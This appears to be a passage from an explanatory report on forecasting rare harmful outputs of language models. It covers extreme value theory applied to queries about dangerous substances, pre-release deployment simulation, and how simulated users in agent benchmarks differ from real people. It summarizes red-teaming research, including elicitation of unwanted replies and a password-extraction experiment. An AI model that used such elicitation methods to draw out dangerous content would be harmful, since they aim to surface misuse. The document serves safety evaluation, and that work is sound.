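| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Fixing the shape removes the parameter that made the crash estimates unstable, but it biases the forecast if the tail is not exponential. With only ten scores, the slope is also uncertain by roughly 40%. An error of that size in the rate at which scores rise would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 0.35% or 5%.

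### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. For most tests, they computed the probability of one specific unwanted sentence or of a key word in it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When forecasting the chance of at least one unwanted reply, they went up to 500,000 queries by reusing some. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from powers of ten to factors.

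| Forecast | Typical error, EVT | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted reply (1,000 test queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The EVT forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the forecast based on the normal distribution was too low in 72%. Some of the error is unavoidable because the highest value among 90,000 queries is random.

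The probability of one sentence leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test with 10,000 queries per substance, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key word. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but with 100 replies the smallest nonzero estimate is 1%, so the highest probability had much less room to vary than in the main tests.

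Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to make such estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling needed. They also took 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, split the resulting 7,725 queries at random, and used EVT to forecast the worst case among 70% of them from the other 30%. They found the forecast reliable, but the test was easy, because the larger part was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller and practically every question appeared in both. Rewording a question often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with one wording per question could miss the dangerous wordings.

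Other work estimates rare probabilities without extrapolating. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its estimates as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

### Which premises carry over from traffic

An elicitation probability measures closeness to failure better than time-to-collision does. It is the probability of failure itself, so queries with equal values are equally close to failure if the developer has defined the unwanted reply well. A developer can also send the same queries to an updated model, whereas near misses recorded with a car's old software may no longer apply.

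The premise that the same causes act all along the scale can still be false. If one query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that the model handles badly, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no such queries. The line then describes only the other queries, just as a fit to attentive drivers' near misses leaves out drivers who fall asleep.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast error into noise, curvature of the tail, and the effect of a kind of query missing from the sample. With the usual fitting method, noise tends to make the forecast too high, while a missing kind of query makes it too low. Jones and colleagues seldom underestimated the risk, perhaps because a single program wrote all their queries about each substance, so probably no kind was missing.

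The forecast did worse on real users' queries. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 messages to 2,050. Either a tail heavier than exponential or a kind of message missing from the sample could cause this.

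Both studies mostly assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a version of the Wasserstein distance, and still differ by any amount at a large enough number of queries. In one experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error was 4.5 times as large when the test set contained only the mildest kind of attempt to obtain the password.

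The proposed remedy is to train the language model until its tail follows the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of query, so it can't help with a kind that nobody has thought of.

### Test queries from real conversations

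Test queries are most likely to resemble real ones if they come from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They count 20 kinds of unwanted replies, without extrapolating. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as part of the company's safety review.

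Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the predicted rates with those observed after release. The average error was a factor of 1.75 when the predictions used recent conversations and 2.44 when they used WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of behavior whose rate changed by at least half.

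The worst prediction was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for behavior common enough to count, users' messages changed too little between releases to cause large errors. The method can't show whether this holds for rarer behavior. As Williams and colleagues note, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

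Researchers can instead sample artificial queries from a distribution they define. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies, with as few as 200 queries. The estimates vary substantially with the chosen distribution, and the researchers say the results do not measure how common the behavior is in real use.

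### Why agents need simulated users

Developers can test a single reply from a language model by replaying recorded conversations. But an agent that books flights or writes software exchanges many messages with its user, and no recording shows how the user would have responded to a new agent's first message. Developers therefore often have another language model play the user. This simulated user has the same role as the behavior model in traffic simulation.

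Angell and colleagues extend their importance-sampling formula to such conversations. As in traffic simulation, the weights do not correct for errors in the model of human behavior, which here is the simulated user.

Suppose an agent wrongly grants a refund only to customers who ask again after each of five refusals. If real customers ask again 25% of the time, about one in 1,000 will ask all five times. If simulated customers ask again only 10% of the time, one in 100,000 will, and the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too low. The simulation is off by a factor of 2.5 at each refusal, and these errors multiply, as they do over the steps of an emergency stop.

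### How simulated users differ from real ones

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* called direct comparisons of simulated and real users scarce, but several have appeared since. The largest test with people is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compared 451 people with 31 language models. Both played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The table shows the share of messages with certain features, which the researchers identified mainly from word lists and text patterns.

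| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent failed in 36.4% of tasks with people but in as few as 22.2% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as simulated users than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, probably because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

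In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 τ-bench tasks. They chose the tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by their success rate with simulated users. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this is chance, because the simulated rates come from only five runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

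Among failed conversations, the user was also more often the main cause when the user was a person (62% of 45) than when the user was simulated (40% of 45). *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) removes failures caused by the user or the test environment before comparing success rates. This makes the comparison of agents fairer, but it discards the failures that a confused customer would cause.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 groups by the user's behavior. They then measured how much the two distributions across these groups differed, on a scale where identical distributions score 0. On coding tasks, the best of 24 simulated users scored 0.246, while two sets of real users compared with each other scored 0.028. But with 5,000 real conversations, the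 average group contains ten, so behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has no group of its own.

A simulated user may also score well despite serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed simulated users to show ten faults, such as stopping early or accepting broken work. Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six, and their combined scores were higher for users who accepted broken work than for unaltered ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but because each fault was instructed, the test does not show whether they would detect one that occurs once in thousands of conversations.

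### Rare users remain unmeasured

None of these studies measures whether simulated users become severely confused, persistent or hostile as often as real users do. The closest measurements are the average rates of uncertain and accusatory language in the 451-person study. That study has about 500 conversations with people, so behavior that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of not appearing in it. The participants were also paid to play a customer, and may have been more patient than someone who has lost real money.

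Some developers build difficult behavior into simulated users. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who ask for unavailable services or turn from polite requests to aggressive demands. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user to show 13 realistic behaviors, such as not answering a clarifying question or gradually changing its goal. Like the crash generators for traffic, these simulators produce rare behavior on request rather than at its real frequency.

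Measuring that frequency looks more feasible here than in traffic. Estimating the rate of a one-in-10,000 behavior to within a factor of two takes about 80,000 conversations, and WildChat has a million. Measuring it in simulated users is easier still, because a simulated user is a language model, so researchers can estimate the probability of a hostile message without waiting for the model to produce one.

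The main difficulty is recognizing the behavior. If an automatic grader wrongly labels one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as hostile, a million conversations yield about 1,000 false alarms and at most 100 real cases. People could review the 1,100 or so flagged conversations, but they would also have to check a sample of the rest for hostility the grader missed. WildChat's users were chatting with a free assistant, so their rate of hostility may not apply to customers whose flight has just been canceled.
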